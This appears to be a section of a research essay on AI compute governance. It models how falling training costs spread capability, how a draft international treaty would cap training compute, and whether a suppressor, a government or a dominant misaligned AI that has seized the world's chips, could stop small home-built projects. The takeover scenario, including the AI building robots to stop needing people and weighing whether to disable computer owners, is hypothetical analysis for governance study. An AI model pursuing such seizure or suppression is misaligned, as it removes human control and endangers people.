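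Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper training. They use "compute efficiency" for the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute, so the term covers cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. If i is the spending and p the performance of the resulting model, then

p = f(i)

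and f rises over time for every i. The *access effect* is that a given p costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that the same spending buys a higher p each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and anyone still willing to spend $1,000 in 2021 could have trained a better one.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each spending a constant amount. The large company reaches a dangerous capability first and the individual reaches it last. But every improvement that helps the individual also helps the large company, so the large company has moved well past that capability by the time the individual gets there.

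The example assumes that all three use the same methods and only models they trained themselves. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. Efficiency gains that grow with scale would widen it further. If someone publishes or steals a model's weights, the lead narrows immediately.

A dominant AI that had seized all of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP a year, 200 million times as much as one gaming card. On the benchmark scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, capability rises by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so the AI's lead would be

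0.168 × ln(2 × 10^8) ≈ 3.2

This is three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If better algorithms help both sides equally, the lead stays at 3.2 however little compute training needs. Putting only a hundredth of the chips into training would reduce the lead to 2.4. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, so these numbers are rough.

Whether the leading developers' advantage protects a suppressor depends on whether the danger comes from relative or absolute capability, a distinction Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) draw in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. If the danger depends on who has the best model, regulators can concentrate on the few developers with the most compute, even while older capabilities spread. If a fixed level of capability is dangerous whatever others have, the danger comes from that capability spreading to more developers.

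The outcome of a fight between two AIs over the same computers depends mostly on their relative capabilities. Pilz and colleagues point out that where one side gains only what the other loses, as in high-speed trading, a slight advantage can bring most of the rewards. A dominant AI's advantage over a home-built system would be enormous, so for most purposes the home-built system would not be a rival.

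### When a weaker system could still do harm

Some harms need only a fixed level of capability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total according to Sastry and colleagues. One server with eight H100s could perform that many in a year. The same researchers worry that someone could use successors trained on biological data to identify new pathogens. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

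A pathogen would not infect an AI, so it would hurt a misaligned AI only while the AI still needed people to run its mines and factories. A program that finds software flaws would be a more direct threat, but the dominant AI could search its own software first, with better models and many more copies of them.

Having the better model does not always help, because attack can be easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. They cite a review of military cases by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that the balance between attack and defence varied a great deal. A dominant AI seems better placed to defend itself than a government is to defend its people, because the AI could keep copies of itself in many places, while a government has to protect millions of people, any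 of whom a pathogen could infect.

A small system might also improve itself. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could substantially help build a harmful successor, even if it could do little harm directly. But to overtake a dominant AI, the small system would have to improve faster than an opponent that started with better algorithms and far more chips.

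A home-built AI might nearly match the quality of the suppressor's if there is a limit to how good an AI can usefully become, although the suppressor would still be running far more copies. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up when the leaders approach such a limit.

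The suppressor might also choose to stop improving. Pilz and colleagues note that the gap between developers could narrow if the leaders put safety ahead of capability. A misaligned AI would have a similar reason to hold back if it couldn't be sure a more capable successor would share its goals.

The risk to the suppressor also depends on the number of hidden projects. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing something that defeats the suppressor. With a thousand projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%, and with a million it is 63%. An AI that expected to control the world for a very long time might go to great lengths to avoid even a 0.1% risk. But the calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. If the suppressor's defences can handle one home-built system, they can probably handle most others of the same kind.

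A dominant AI would have good reason to stop every small project only in unusual circumstances, such as if AI ability had a ceiling or the AI were extremely averse to small risks. An AI that is still weak and dependent on people would have a stronger reason to do so.

### Why governments are in a worse position

A government that bans dangerous AI gives up the performance effect, because it stops its own developers from training better models. The access effect continues for anyone who ignores the ban. The lead that would protect a dominant AI therefore shrinks from the day the ban begins, and the government must judge the threat by the absolute capability a hidden project could reach.

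The government could keep better models for defence only if it could control them. Pilz and colleagues argue that if advanced models are inherently uncontrollable, they would be hard to use for defence, and the ability to build them would spread even if every leading developer refused to release one. They think a coordinated pause would work only while few developers have the capability, and that a long pause may need strict worldwide oversight of compute.

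In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject relying on defence. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect AI systems to be able to attack important computer networks before anyone has secured them. They also expect superintelligent AI to make new technologies possible, at least one of which would be too dangerous and too hard to defend against.

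The argument is weaker for systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Governments can limit some harms by controlling what people need to carry them out. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to make a pathogen from a design. Such measures would be less effective against an AI that pursued its own goals and could look for ways around the controls.

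### How far the proposals for a ban would reach

Scher and colleagues, all at MIRI, have written out a full draft treaty, led by the United States and China, with numerical limits. It gives one of the most detailed pictures of whom a worldwide ban would have to reach. The draft would

- prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, with American and Chinese inspectors present;
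- leave runs below 10^22 FLOP alone;
- prohibit further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, since many of their weights are already public.

The upper limit is a little below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues chose it because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve.

Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have 120 days to place them in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone could break the ban with an undeclared cluster, but slowly. The draft counts separate machines as one cluster if they work together on the same job, to stop people from splitting a large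 cluster into small ones.

Scher and colleagues think a lower chip limit would be hard to enforce. They think authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They say even the 16-chip limit would be challenging to enforce, but that it might have to fall to eight.

Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the largest cluster a government could safely ignore would shrink by two-thirds each year, until "widespread consumer computers" became dangerous and monitoring data centres was no longer enough. They doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers and consider it morally undesirable. This is their main reason for proposing to restrict research as well as hardware.

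The table shows how quickly the 16-chip limit would have to fall, measured in gaming cards that each count as a twelfth of an H100. The limit starts at 192 cards, and the table assumes that this original limit has no slack.

| Efficiency gain per year | Limit after 5 years | Limit after 10 years | Years until the limit is one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 77 cards | 31 cards | 29 |
| 1.5× | 25 cards | 3 cards | 13 |
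| 2× | 6 cards | less than one | 8 |
| 3× | less than one | less than one | 5 |

At the 3× rate, the treaty would have to cover single gaming cards within five years. At 1.2×, a plausible rate for a field that has lost most of its researchers, it would not have to do so for almost three decades. The limit probably leaves some margin, though. If the first dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP, 16 H100s would need 2,000 years to train it, and the compute requirement would have to fall a thousandfold before they could finish in two years. That would take a little over six years at 3× and 38 years at 1.2×.

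Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2×, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump after the ban began might come with little warning.

In August 2026, Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, examined how governments could lose the ability to impose such a ban. He concludes that if algorithmic progress continues unabated, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, "for example if a single consumer GPU were sufficient" to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government could recover from a failure of its chip monitoring.

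He also warns that governments may not recognise the point at which they lose control, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. He therefore recommends acting early. This advice makes sense for a government that wants to keep the option of a ban, but it isn't evidence that home computers will become sufficient.

### Ways to stop small projects without disabling their owners

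#### Collecting the chips or letting them wear out

A suppressor could take away the hardware and leave its owners otherwise alone. Scher and colleagues propose that governments trace chips through sales records, require owners to report them, and reward people who reveal hidden ones. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep them in a monitored facility and use them remotely, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Chips already sold illegally would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

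Stopping the supply of new AI chips would be easier than finding the chips people already own. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Stopping production of these AI chips would hardly affect phones, cars and ordinary computers.

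Gaming cards are harder to fit into this plan. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on building controls into chips, describes three policies for consumer cards powerful enough to matter for AI: exempting them, requiring owners to register them, or banning their sale. The paper favours exemption, because recalling the cards people already own would probably be impractical and the drawbacks of restrictions would outweigh the benefits. Sastry and colleagues also want to exempt consumer hardware, to protect privacy and limit the concentration of power. Both recommendations suit a world in which one card cannot train anything dangerous. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that consumer hardware may become harder to distinguish from dangerous AI hardware, and that governments might then need other tools.

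A suppressor could also stop card production and wait for existing cards to fail. If a tenth failed each year, an invented rate, 12% would be left after 20 years, so ten million cards would shrink to about 1.2 million. Fewer people would own cards, but each working card could do as much as before. For people who pool their cards, the losses would cancel an efficiency gain of about 1.11× a year, which is near the bottom of the plausible range under suppression. Owners could also store spare cards unused, which would presumably make them last longer.

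Destroying the chips and factories would be more thorough. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that broke the ban might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI and they think governments can track the chips instead. A dominant AI might care less about what people lost, but it would need chips and factories for itself.

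#### Watching the people who know how

Far fewer people can build an advanced AI than own a fast computer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They think millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Which of these numbers matters depends on the hidden project's goal. Finding a new method probably takes someone from one of the smaller groups. Repeating a published method on one server takes much less skill, and even less with good software or an AI assistant.

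Scher and colleagues propose interviewing former AI researchers, tracking where they work, and offering asylum and money to whistleblowers. They also cite an international centre, founded in 1994, that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. Paying a few thousand people well would cost far less than inspecting millions of homes.

Suppression would considerably restrict those people's freedom. Sastry and colleagues write that privacy and the freedoms of thought and association rightly limit how far governments can control talented individuals. Researchers could also move to a country that refused to take part, or work on a secret government programme closed to foreign inspectors.

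#### Monitoring the computers

A suppressor could let people keep their computers but monitor how they use them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes hardware that reports its computation directly to an international agency. However, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), commercial GPUs have no trustworthy, tamper-evident way to record how they are used. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline a software update that added one. They cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into the chip would take two to five years to develop, and think fitting it to existing chips might take another one or two.

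Until then, the draft treaty relies on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use in a limited number of buildings. Those methods would work less well in homes. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American household, so a cluster of 16 might stand out in a house, but a single gaming card's power use would look like that of any other appliance. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for data traffic typical of pooled training runs, although he thinks skilled operators might disguise it. Traffic monitoring would not help against a project that used only one machine.

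He also recommends a cheaper measure that governments could start now, limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them remote access to chips in large data centres instead. This would prevent some of the spread that would otherwise need policing later, but it would also make small buyers dependent on a few cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control of computing could help powerful groups suppress dissent or entrench themselves, and that hackers could exploit remote switches for disabling chips.

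#### Containing whatever gets built

Finally, the suppressor could let some projects succeed but limit what their models can do. If it guards nearly all the remaining chips, an escaped home-built AI has little hardware to spread to. This suits a dominant AI with a large lead better than it suits a government, because people under a government would still want millions of connected computers for ordinary work, and an AI could do harm through them without seizing a data centre.

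These measures could reinforce one another, so no single one would have to work perfectly. Suppose that collecting chips leaves a tenth of potential projects with enough hardware, monitoring catches nine tenths of those, and containment stops 99% of the rest. One potential project in 10,000 would then become a serious threat. These figures are invented, and a competent group that evaded one measure would probably be better than average at evading the others.

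### Narrow, widening and population-wide suppression

The narrowest campaign would close the leading laboratories, the large data centres and the factories that make AI chips. That would be enough if the compute requirement stopped falling while it was still too high for small owners to meet, or if the suppressor's lead made small systems harmless to it.

Stopping only the larger projects could be enough for a suppressor that needed just a few years. A misaligned AI might spend five years building robots and factories that no longer depended on people. Even if algorithmic efficiency kept improving 3× a year, a requirement of 10^27 FLOP would fall only to about 4 × 10^24 over those five years, which would still take 16 H100s eight years. A government might also want only a short pause, although Scher and colleagues think five years might be too little to make superintelligent AI safe and want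 to be able to pause for decades.

A narrow campaign would fail if the weights of a dangerous model had already escaped. According to Barnett, verifying that someone has deleted a model is an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. Governments would then have to control even the small clusters that could run the model.

Suppression that widens over time starts with the same targets and then lowers its limits as the requirement falls. To set the limits, the suppressor has to know how good the best methods have become. Inspectors under the draft treaty would learn some of this by testing models from the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but they would learn less about methods that people kept secret.

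Widening a ban to smaller clusters works if the authorities lower the limit each time before small projects can use better algorithms, and if they can find clusters of the new size. The widening also has to end before it reaches home computers. It could end if the computing power required for advanced AI levels off, if research restrictions slow the decline in that requirement to almost nothing, or if the suppressor no longer needs the ban, for example because a government has learned to build advanced AI safely. A sudden discovery, such as the brain-like method that Byrnes expects, could cut the requirement from large clusters to gaming cards before the authorities had lowered any limit.

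Population-wide suppression would be necessary only if a home computer could train something dangerous to the suppressor, and if collecting graphics cards, watching experts, monitoring and containment together left too much risk. A government would probably have lost control by then. A dominant AI might still be in control, but it could reach every computer owner without disabling anyone, for instance by exchanging people's graphics cards for weaker ones or supplying computers that it monitored. It would disable people only if that took fewer resources or left it at less risk than the alternatives.

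Replacing the graphics cards might work only temporarily. A laptop that performs 10^12 FLOP per second would take 32 years to do what a gaming card does in one. If algorithms improved 1.2× a year, the compute requirement would fall 32-fold in 19 years, and at 3× a year it would take a little over three. If the requirement could fall that far, the suppressor would then have to deal with ordinary computers as well.
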